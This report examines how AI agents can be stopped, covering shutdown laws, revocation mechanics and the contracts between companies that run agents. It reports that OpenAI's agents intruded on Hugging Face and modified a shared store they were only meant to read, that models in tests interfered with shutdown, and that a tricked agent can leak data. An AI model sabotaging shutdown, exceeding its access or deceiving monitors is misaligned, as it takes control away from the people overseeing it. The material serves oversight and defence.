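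Authentication takes time, however, and the login system may be down or under the intruder's control. The wholesaler should therefore have another way to reach the gateway, such as a telephone number and a code agreed in advance. For physical equipment, Perez wants a manual control that works without credentials. His example is a child with no account who is home alone when an oven run by an agent overheats. Being in the kitchen is rough but adequate proof that the child may turn the oven off, and someone sending a remote order can't offer that proof.

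Expiring credentials make a company less reliant on stop orders. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. If the payment helper's access lapses every hour unless someone renews it, the payments eventually stop when nobody acts, and an attacker who wants them to continue has to forge a renewal. The helper can still make 60 payments in an hour, so the wholesaler would need the stop button as well.

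### Authority across several companies

The wholesaler is the deployer, the company that puts the agents to work. In practice it depends on several other companies, each of which can stop something without the wholesaler's permission.

| Company | What it can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's answers | The agent's program, possibly with another model |
| Deployer | Its own agents and their credentials | Payments that the gateway has accepted |
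| Cloud host | The servers running the agent's program | Copies of the program on other servers |
| Tool owner, such as the payment gateway | Requests to its own service | The agent's use of other tools |

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should shut down AI built into business software. The company deploying the agents is usually the better choice, since it knows what they are supposed to do and what a halt would disrupt. Other companies should still be free to protect their own systems, as Hugging Face did in response to an intrusion in July 2026, four days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

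The legal right to shut out someone else's software is not fully settled. When LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that automatically collected data from its site, hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block. LinkedIn prevailed only after more than five years, through its contract terms and a settlement. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this one. A payment gateway would be wise to reserve, in its terms of service, the right to refuse an agent's requests.

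The contracts between these companies need to settle at least the following:

- who at each company can give and receive a stop order at any hour, and how they prove who they are;
- how quickly the recipient must act, and whether it may ask for reasons first;
- when a supplier may stop a customer's agents on its own initiative, and how it must tell the customer;
- who confirms that each part has stopped, and whose agreement a restart needs.

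The faster a stop order must be carried out, the less time there is to check the reasons for it. A gateway operator that must act within two minutes cannot examine the wholesaler's evidence, so it will want protection from blame if the order turns out to be mistaken.

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Perez points out that the Act does not specify what they owe one another when the system has to stop. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still runs the model and has the most control over it. In that case, the contract should oblige the developer to stop the system when the new provider orders it.

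Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later said that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have left. If the wholesaler's agent has opened an account with a service that has no agreement with the wholesaler, the wholesaler can ask the service to close the account. Only a court or a public authority with the necessary powers can order the service to close it.

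## When a government may order a stop

Few public authorities have a power designed for ordering a company to stop an AI agent. Laws on stopping AI take three forms, which Perez uses to sort the forty instruments in his survey:

- a public power, which lets an authority order a company to halt a system or service;
- a private duty, which obliges a company to halt it on its own initiative in certain circumstances;
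- a design duty, which obliges a company to build the system so that someone can halt it.

A government order to stop an AI system needs a working means of stopping it. Without such an order, a stop button may go unused if the only people allowed to press it work for the company that profits from the system.

### The seven binding laws

Perez found binding requirements in the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean framework acts, two Chinese sets of measures and California's AI Transparency Act. His count is generous. Under the Californian law, a provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. He counts one of the Korean acts only because an order to end a violation might force a company to stop offering its system.

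Only three of the seven (the EU act, the other Korean act and Vietnam's law) provide a way to stop a system in operation. But Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI. Texas, for example, can suspend an unsafe self-driving vehicle's authorization, so governments have somewhat more power than the survey suggests. He also counted every enacted law, including several not yet in effect.

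The main provisions differ in who acts, on what evidence and against what:

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 14(4)(e) | The provider builds in a stop button or similar procedure, and the deployer's human overseer uses it | None specified; the overseer judges | A high-risk system, which must halt in a safe state |
| EU AI Act, article 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk | The deployer's own use of a high-risk system |
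| EU AI Act, article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission, by a request to the provider | None specified; the Commission judges | The availability of a general-purpose model on the market |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency, by a request to a developer, provider or user | Imminent harm to life or body | The technology's operation and the services it provides |
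| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, article 12 | Developers and providers; a state agency may also require it | A serious incident | The system, through temporary suspension or recall |

The EU has all three forms, but they don't work together. Article 14 requires a stop button, but no public authority may use it. National authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a risky system, and can give it up to 15 working days to comply. An agent that sends one payment a minute, eight hours a day, would send 7,200 in that time. The Commission's power over general-purpose models carries a heavier penalty, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But that power covers whether a model is on the market, not what a particular agent is doing with it.

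That leaves the deployer, which has to judge for itself whether its system presents a risk. Perez objects that the deployer relies on the provider's instructions and has no independent way to find out what they omit. The duty also covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so it probably wouldn't apply to the wholesaler's purchasing agent.

Korea's article 60 comes closest to an emergency stop. An agency head can request a shutdown without knowing the cause or proving that anyone broke a rule, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, any agency head may make the request, so none is clearly responsible for making it. The act also lets the science minister recommend, but not require, that companies build a shutdown function. A company could therefore receive a binding request it cannot fulfill, and it might well argue that this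 is good cause. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, adds no power to halt a running system, though it funds research into how the emergency shutdown might work.

Vietnam divides the work more clearly. Companies must act on a serious incident, and the state agency may step in when necessary, whether or not the companies have acted. The weakness is that the agency can step in only after a serious incident. Oddly, a transitional rule is stricter on older systems. Those running when the law took effect in March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and during that time the agency may suspend them merely for posing a risk of serious harm.

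China's measures mainly concern illegal content and consumer services. Under its 2026 rules on human-like chatbots, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Regulators can also order a stop, but normally only if the provider has refused to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious.

US law gives the government no comparable power. Laws in California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, but do not authorize the officials who receive the reports to interrupt a model. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, sets up voluntary early access for the government but creates no power to halt anything. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by thezvi, quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal agency has clear authority to step in.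 In their own safety frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI undertake to delay or withhold development or deployment in some circumstances, but do not commit to halting a model that is already running.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after that executive order, the US government brought about a worldwide withdrawal of two AI models anyway, by using export controls.

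Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 became available to the public on 9 June 2026. It used classifiers, programs that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, a law firm's account of the new US controls. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had to withdraw both versions from Americans as well. A design duty might have prevented this, but only if the people drafting it had foreseen that officials would want to divide users by nationality.

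The government and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence. The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but published neither the directive nor a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

The last of these replies is weak, because an emergency stop is supposed to come before the harm. The point about other models is stronger because, if it is true, the directive took a useful tool away from people without reducing the danger much. A flaw in Fable's safeguards also does little to explain the action against Mythos, which already lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to selected users. The government may have had good answers, but outsiders cannot tell without a published finding.

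Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

By 26 June the government had loosened the restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, the government validated the fix, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive. This was a fairly sensible way to end a stop, although no law required these steps.

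In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest, at a government request based on voluntary agreements. The government had held back two companies' models within a month, without any law on stopping AI. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the Anthropic episode as further evidence that the US needs a more stable system of regulation.

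### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with one cosponsor. The bill would let the federal government order an AI system to stop, and would be the first American law to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. It will lapse in early January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

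The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These conditions would exempt the wholesaler but could include a large software company that builds its products on someone else's model. Homeland Security would update both definitions every year.

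Covered companies would have to be able to take four measures:

1. stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
2. end users' access;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
4. shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these, or another proportionate measure, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify, provided that they happen outside structured testing:

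- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

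Perez criticises the bill for reacting to completed incidents instead of imminent harm. That is fair for the second kind of event, but the others need not have hurt anyone, so the Secretary could often act before serious damage. The loss-of-control clause seems too broad, because it sets no minimum level of harm and agents often pursue slightly wrong goals. If the wholesaler's record-editing helper ran on a covered model and tidied up addresses that nobody had asked it to touch, the incident could arguably qualify.

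The exception for testing creates the opposite problem. A lawyer could argue that the July break-in at Hugging Face took place outside OpenAI's test, or that it was part of the test and therefore exempt. The bill may not cover an unreleased model at all, because a company is covered only if it offers the technology to others and earns money from it. The bill would not have authorized the June directive either, because a user's method of getting past safeguards is not one of the four events.

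After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry (the data it records while running). It would also have to tell operators and users how the order affected them, as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

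The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would remain in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail without explanation. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no time limit on the order and no condition for lifting it.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That would ruin the smallest covered company, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company earning $100 million a day could decide that ignoring the order for a week was worth paying $140 million. The Attorney General could still sue it, which is probably the more serious threat.

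### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California's legislature had tried two years earlier to make the ability to shut down a design requirement. S.B. 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative under their control. They would have had to state in advance when they would use this ability and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. In certain circumstances, operators of computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down.

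The bill therefore covered more of training and computing than the federal bill does, but it did not give the government power to order a running system shut down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

After the Hugging Face attack, Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that revived parts of the bill he had rejected (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), but it did not require any company to install a kill switch. It gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). They were to consider a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models, with independent organisations regularly checking that it worked. They would also consider placing independent auditors inside the laboratories and adding loss-of-control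 events to the incidents that companies must report (Random Length News, 2026, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*).

Four experts advised the state: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go well beyond S.B. 1047. They would let state officials order an immediate shutdown and require developers of large systems to show that they could carry one out.

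UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, lists the proposed conditions for a shutdown order. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

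CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as a backstop for when a company refuses to contain its own system. If the state must first establish that the company has refused, it might lose valuable time. It would be better to let officials act at once when the company is slow or cannot be reached.

None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them. A proposed ballot measure, summarised by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, would also create a commission that could issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in a company's AI capabilities.

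Members of Congress made their own shutdown proposals in the same week as California. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. The objection applies more to California's "compelling evidence" standard than to a threshold of ten deaths. A state official would need some expertise to recognise a serious risk of losing control, and would probably get most of the evidence from the company concerned.

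### Should governments have this power?

The main argument for a statutory power is the developer's conflict of interest. A developer loses revenue and reputation by stopping its own model, and it also knows the most about whether the model is dangerous. If the developer misjudges the danger, customers can only stop their own use of the model, and contracts don't help third parties whom an agent harms.

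The June directive is another reason to have a law written for emergency shutdowns. When officials have no suitable power, they use one designed for something else. The government used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so its order was based on nationality, even though a flaw in the safeguards concerns every user. A law written for the purpose could have allowed a narrower order, such as one suspending the pattern of use that exploited the flaw.

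The bill's supporters also argue that the ability to stop allows faster progress. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in a statement from Rep. Lieu's office, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." The argument would be stronger if the lack of a kill switch were slowing companies down.

**Political abuse.** A government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes, or threaten to use it to win concessions. According to Mondaq, the US government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the June directive because of the company's limits on how others could use its technology, and the two were still in court over it. This does not show that the directive was retaliation, but because the order was unpublished, the public has little reason to rule that out. Days before the directive, Heath (2026) made a similar complaint in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* about an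 executive order that relied on broad discretion and sought to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

Supporters can reply that the government evidently has the power already, and that a statute would at least attach conditions to it. This is a good reply only if the conditions are strict and officials cannot avoid them. The AI Kill Switch Act does not stop the Commerce Department from issuing another export-control directive, so a president who found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to the old one. The bill ought therefore to specify when officials may use other powers to halt an AI system.

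Many businesses would lose tools they rely on if officials shut down a widely used model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about the federal bill, and Mondaq warns companies outside the US that they could lose access to essential tools. For a hospital or a water company, a sudden stop might be more dangerous than the fault that led to it.

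The best answer is a narrower stop, such as suspending only one pattern of use. Under the federal bill, Homeland Security must consider requiring measures such as slowing a system down or moving users to an earlier version. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. This would be expensive, but such organisations need a plan for outages anyway.

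**Attacks on the shutdown mechanism.** A mechanism that can shut down a model for millions of people would attract attackers. The danger is greatest if officials can shut the model down remotely themselves. Under the federal bill, the government would send an order and the company would carry it out, so an attacker would have to deceive the company's staff, who could telephone the department to check. Companies need a way to turn off their own models even without a law. The law would add one more person whom an attacker could impersonate, but that risk is manageable if the government and the company agree in advance how to verify an order.

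An American order does not bind a foreign company, and a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. S.B. 1047 reflected this limit by covering only derivatives under the developer's control.

This objection shows that the power would be incomplete, but it could still be worth having. The June withdrawal worked because Anthropic controlled the service that ran both versions. To stop an agent that can change models or move to another server, the government would need to give its order to someone else.

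### Orders to infrastructure providers

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors those servers use and the power supply. No law now in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none provides for halting an agent at several places at once.

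He proposes an emergency power to fill part of this gap. The agency that oversees the system could order infrastructure companies to interrupt specified activity by agents when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Those companies include the ones that rent out computing power, host models, or run the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools.

His safeguards are stricter than those in the other American proposals:

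| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | Companies that offer the largest AI systems | Developers of advanced models | Computing providers, model hosts and gateways |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Serious, imminent harm |
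| When the order ends | No limit stated | When the imminent danger has passed | After a short fixed period, unless the agency shows again that it is necessary |
| How to challenge it | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | A court, which may suspend the order | Prompt review |

Each order would also have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and specify the conditions for resuming the activity and who could certify that they had been met. The expiry date is the most valuable of these safeguards because it requires officials to produce evidence to continue a stop. Without it, the company would have to persuade officials to end the stop, and they risk little by leaving it in place.

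Suppose an intruder has copied the wholesaler's payment helper to an unknown server, together with a working credential. An order to the model's developer may achieve nothing, because the copy can switch to another model. An order to a cloud host would require finding the right host first. But ordering the payment gateway to refuse that credential stops the payments wherever the program is running. So gateways seem the most useful recipients of such orders, at least when the agent depends on a service that few companies offer.

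A cloud host is in a harder position because it can see that a customer's server is busy but may not know whether an agent is running on it or what the agent is doing. If the host cannot isolate the activity named in the order, it may have to shut off all of the customer's service, much as Anthropic had to withdraw its models from everyone. Perez would therefore require an interruption plan before deployment, binding on every company whose help would be needed to stop the system. Such a plan is practical for a known system like the wholesaler's, but an intruder's copy would not have one.

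Some researchers would go further and build the control into the processors, which, like expiring credentials, would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorisation. But if the authority that issued the renewals failed or came under an attacker's control, every processor that depended on it could stop, including those running hospitals' systems. A government that has never ordered such a stop would do better to begin with the much smaller power to interrupt one agent's requests at a gateway.

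## Which agents, workflows and tools a stop covers

Whoever orders a stop also has to decide which agents, workflows, tools and credentials it covers. This scope can easily be too small or too large. If an intruder has altered five suppliers' records and the wholesaler's clerk holds payments to only one of them, payments meant for the other four still go to the intruder. Halting every agent in the company would also stop customers' refunds.

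### A map of delegations

A company can work out what a stop covers from a map of who gave authority to whom. Each person, agent, credential and scheduled job is a point on the map, and an arrow runs from A to B if B acts on authority that A passed on. At the wholesaler, the finance manager authorised the purchasing agent, which delegated work to its two helpers. The payment helper holds a credential for the gateway and has set up jobs in the scheduler.

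After a revocation, a permission should survive only if an unbroken chain of grants still connects it to a person entitled to grant it. If the wholesaler revokes the purchasing agent, both helpers, the payment credential and the scheduled jobs all lose the authority it gave them. But if the customer-service manager has separately authorised the payment helper to send refunds, the refunds continue, because that chain doesn't pass through the purchasing agent.

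AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), one company's early draft of a standard for agents, contains the same rule for delegation chains of any length. Without such a rule, stopping a parent agent does not stop its child agents, according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*.

However, a map of delegations doesn't show how one agent can influence another without giving it authority. The record-editing helper gives the payment helper no authority, but the payment helper pays whatever account the record-editing helper has entered. If the wholesaler revokes only the record-editing helper, the payment helper keeps paying the wrong account.

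The map therefore needs a second kind of arrow, from whoever writes a piece of data to whoever acts on it. These arrows are useful as a list of what to check or hold next. Revocation should not follow them automatically, because most agents in a company read data that others have written, and almost every stop would otherwise spread to all of them.

### Seven sizes of stop

The table compares stops of different sizes at the wholesaler. It assumes that the finance manager also has an agent that reminds customers about unpaid bills.

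| Stop aimed at | What it may miss | Legitimate work it halts |
|---|---|---|
| One action, such as a single payment | The next payment to the same account | That payment, if the account is genuine |
| One session, meaning the payment helper's current login | A new login by the same helper | Other payments the helper was entering |
| One tool, the payment gateway | Further changes to supplier records | Refunds and honest supplier payments |
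| One agent, the payment helper | Another agent that can use the gateway | Refunds and honest supplier payments |
| All agents acting for the finance manager | Other people's agents that rely on the altered records | Reminders about unpaid bills |
| The purchasing workflow, from order to payment | A forged email in a mailbox that other workflows also read | Orders for new stock |
| The whole fleet, meaning every agent in the company | A stolen credential in use outside the company | Everything the agents do, including fraud checks |

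AEGIS's kill switch can target a session, an agent or all the agents acting for one person. AEGIS also provides for revoking a single capability, which is close to cutting one agent off from one tool. It has no setting for a workflow, probably because a workflow can depend on several people's authority. A company that wants to halt a workflow with one command should label that workflow's jobs and credentials in advance.

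Stopping a session may achieve little, because an agent that is still authorised can open another. It can help if the agent is still working from a forged email, provided that the new session starts without that email.

### Narrow or broad

A narrow stop costs less if the alarm is false, but it may miss the problem if the alarm is real. The arithmetic for deciding whether to stop can also help with choosing the scope. As before, a needless stop costs €200 if it holds only payments to recently changed accounts and €2,000 if it halts all payments, and the danger is real with probability 0.3 and would cost €24,000. If m is the probability that the narrow stop misses a real problem altogether, the expected costs are:

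- narrow stop: 0.3 × m × €24,000 + 0.7 × €200 = €7,200 × m + €140
- broad stop: 0.7 × €2,000 = €1,400

The narrow stop is better if m is below 17.5%. If the probability of real danger is only 0.1, the narrow stop is better as long as m is below 67.5%. This favours a broad stop only when the evidence of danger is strong and the wholesaler doesn't know where the problem is.

At 14:00 the clerk can't estimate m well. If an intruder has stolen the payment credential, holding payments to changed accounts may achieve nothing. The wholesaler would do better to halt all payments, list the recently changed accounts, check who has used the credential, and then release the payments that look safe.

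A broad stop is also more reasonable when many systems may share the same fault. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause, but let those already in the air complete their flights. In 2010, by contrast, a US court blocked a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling that the government had imposed after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Perez reports that the court faulted the government for assuming every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government soon issued a second order to the same effect.

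If the wholesaler's purchasing agent fell for a forged email, that would be a reason to halt all agents using the same model and similar instructions, because they might fall for it too. A wrongly configured payment helper would not be a reason to halt them all. Sometimes a company has no way to limit a stop, which is why Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026.

Read-only access is often a good compromise between a full halt and no stop. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, a business can let an agent check invoices without letting it pay them or edit suppliers' account details. The payment helper could continue to match invoices to orders and draft payments while the gateway blocked them from being sent. If the alarm proved false, staff could release the drafts together. If this reduced the cost of a needless stop to €300, a probability of danger of about 1.2%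 would justify the restriction, compared with 7.7% for a full halt.

But an agent can do harm by reading. AEGIS gives an invented example in which an attacker tricks a security agent into leaking data through its permission to query records. Read-only access would leave that permission in place. If the wholesaler suspects a leak, it should also stop the agent from sending anything out, including emails. Staff should check the drafts one by one, because a faulty agent may have prepared them.

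### Six places where a stop can act

Perez lists six places to halt an agent. They differ in who controls them and in what keeps running after a stop there. He warns that the list is not exhaustive.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there may leave running |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools | Deployer | The agent's program, which may retry or use another tool |
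| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud host | The model, and the program if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with its requests to tools already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, if the only control is on who may acquire them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Work that other systems have already accepted |

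The wholesaler should first block the connection to the payment gateway, because every payment has to pass through it. The record-editing helper could still alter records, so the wholesaler should also block access to the database and then shut down the program. Cutting the power is a last resort because it may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it can't recall messages the agents have already sent.

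The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed a seventh place, the channel through which agents communicate. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Closing such a channel makes it harder for the agents to coordinate but does not halt any of them. The wholesaler's supplier database could also be such a channel if one helper can write notes in it that the other reads.

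On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or operate agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agents' network access and their connections to the infrastructure running the model. A stop may therefore cover these connections as well as the agents' own processes. The NCSC is still developing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

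The NCSC also recommends preparations that make a precise stop easier. Each agent should have its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, and those credentials should expire quickly where possible. If the wholesaler's two helpers share a login, a tool cannot refuse one without refusing the other. The NCSC also recommends separating the agents' programs, their supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible, so that an organisation can cut one off without shutting down the rest. It advises counting keys, access grants and open sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a fault in the agent could affect.

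DIGIT reports that the NCSC considers an isolated environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust arrangement for particularly high-risk work. That would suit a laboratory testing an agent's hacking skills, but not the wholesaler's payment helper, which needs a connection to make payments.

In tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop must rely on controls outside the agent. The NCSC likewise warns against depending only on safeguards built into the model or the agent's software. *Law at the Speed of AI* mentions one commercial example, an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent to a restricted environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave.

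### Revoking authority step by step

A full revocation has six steps. At the wholesaler they would go as follows.

1. Block new tasks. Otherwise the purchasing agent could create another helper with a new credential while staff were revoking the old one.
2. Revoke the credentials of everything within the scope, including any that the agents could use to obtain new ones.
3. Notify the tools. The gateway, mailbox and database need to know which credentials to refuse, and each should confirm that it is refusing them.
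4. Cancel scheduled jobs. A job that the scheduler accepted earlier may run without presenting the agent's credential again.
5. End the processes. Some servers automatically restart a program that has stopped, so it is safer to remove the program's authority first.
6. Verify the stop by looking at the tools' own records for new payments, messages or changes.

Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

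Because the expected loss is €800 a minute, a single command should start the first four steps together, so that nobody has to carry them out by hand one after another. AEGIS would also require the kill switch to take priority over all other requests. It would make revoking the same credential twice harmless, so a colleague who isn't sure whether the clerk has already pressed the button could safely press it again.

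AEGIS would apply a revocation to every action that has not yet taken effect. Its control point would refuse any request it had received but not yet carried out, and would recheck any action waiting for a person's approval. This would cover the wholesaler's 15 queued payments only if they had to pass through that control point.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

Many credentials are tokens that a tool can check without contacting the issuer. Each token carries the issuer's digital signature and an expiry time, and the tool accepts it if the signature is valid and the token hasn't expired. This check is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But a tool that checks nothing else will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

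The time left on the token therefore limits the damage. If the payment helper's queue stays full and, as before, one payment in five goes to the wrong account, a new 60-minute token would allow up to 60 more payments after revocation, with an expected loss of €48,000. A 5-minute token would allow up to five, with an expected loss of €4,000. If the stop comes at a random point in the token's life, the average loss is half as large.

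| How the gateway learns of the revocation | Further payments, at most | Expected misdirected amount |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't, and the token lasts 60 minutes | 60 | €48,000 |
| It fetches a list of revoked tokens every 10 minutes | 10 | €8,000 |
| It doesn't, and the token lasts 5 minutes | 5 | €4,000 |
| It receives a notice within 60 seconds | 1 | €800 |
| It asks the issuer before every payment | 0 | €0 |

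A short-lived token offers this protection only if the helper cannot renew it. If the wholesaler revokes a 5-minute token but not the credential the helper uses to get new ones, the helper can continue indefinitely.

The figures also depend on the helper making only one payment a minute. AEGIS warns that an agent expecting a revocation might rush through its most consequential actions first. If the gateway accepts ten payments a minute, the helper could make 50 before a 5-minute token expires. The gateway should therefore enforce its own limits on speed and spending, as Stanford Law School also recommends.

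Asking the issuer before every payment is the safest method, but it slows each payment slightly and makes the gateway dependent on the issuer. A gateway with thousands of customers may not agree to consult them before every payment. Sending the gateway revocation notices is a reasonable compromise. AEGIS would require a kill-switch command to take effect everywhere within 60 seconds and recommends sending notices instead of waiting for tools to ask. Since a notice can get lost, the tokens should still expire quickly.

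Long chains of delegation can add delay. If each agent checks once a minute whether the agent above it still has authority, a revocation may take three minutes to pass down three links. Checking tokens against one central register of the whole chain is faster. A token should also expire no later than the one it came from. If the purchasing agent has a 5-minute token but gives its helper a 60-minute one, the possible loss at a gateway that doesn't check for revocation is again €48,000.

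Chains that cross company boundaries are harder to stop. AEGIS does not yet specify how a revocation reaches another organisation's systems, and leaves this to a later draft. The wholesaler needs revocation most in these chains, because it cannot end processes on another company's servers.

### When silence means stop

If a gateway checks a token with its issuer and gets no answer, it has to either accept or refuse the payment. Railways faced a similar choice in the nineteenth century. When a train stopped unexpectedly, its guard walked back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and clipped explosive detonators to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the absence of any further signal was "equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal", so the driver could not assume that the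 line was clear.

Many chemical plants use the same principle, so losing power or a control signal moves the plant towards a safe state. Perez notes that this is common practice, though the main technical standard does not require it.

For agents, the wholesaler could set the gateway to accept payments only while a separate control program sends it a "continue" message every minute. If that program fails or an intruder cuts the connection, payments stop automatically.

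The control program sends 480 messages in an eight-hour day. If one in 1,000 goes missing at random, and the gateway stops payments after a single missing message, lost messages will cause a needless stop about every other day. At €2,000 a stop, that costs an average of €960 a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would almost eliminate these stops, but would allow up to two more payments in a real emergency, with an expected loss of €1,600. That seems worthwhile for the wholesaler, though a long network outage would still stop its payments.

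The "continue" message is useful only if something can cause the control program to withhold it. If the program sends it automatically, the message shows that the program is running but is little evidence that the payments are safe. Perez makes a similar point about processors that need regular authorisation, arguing that their value as a safeguard depends on who decides whether to renew it and on what evidence.

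This design is unsuitable where stopping an agent is dangerous. For example, it would suit the wholesaler's fraud-checking agent only if the payments the agent checks stopped at the same time.

### A halted system can still be unsafe

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about 11 kilometres from Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following railway instructions, switched off its electrical breakers.

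No locomotive was then running to supply air to the brakes. As the brakes slowly lost pressure, the train began to roll just before 1 a.m. It derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

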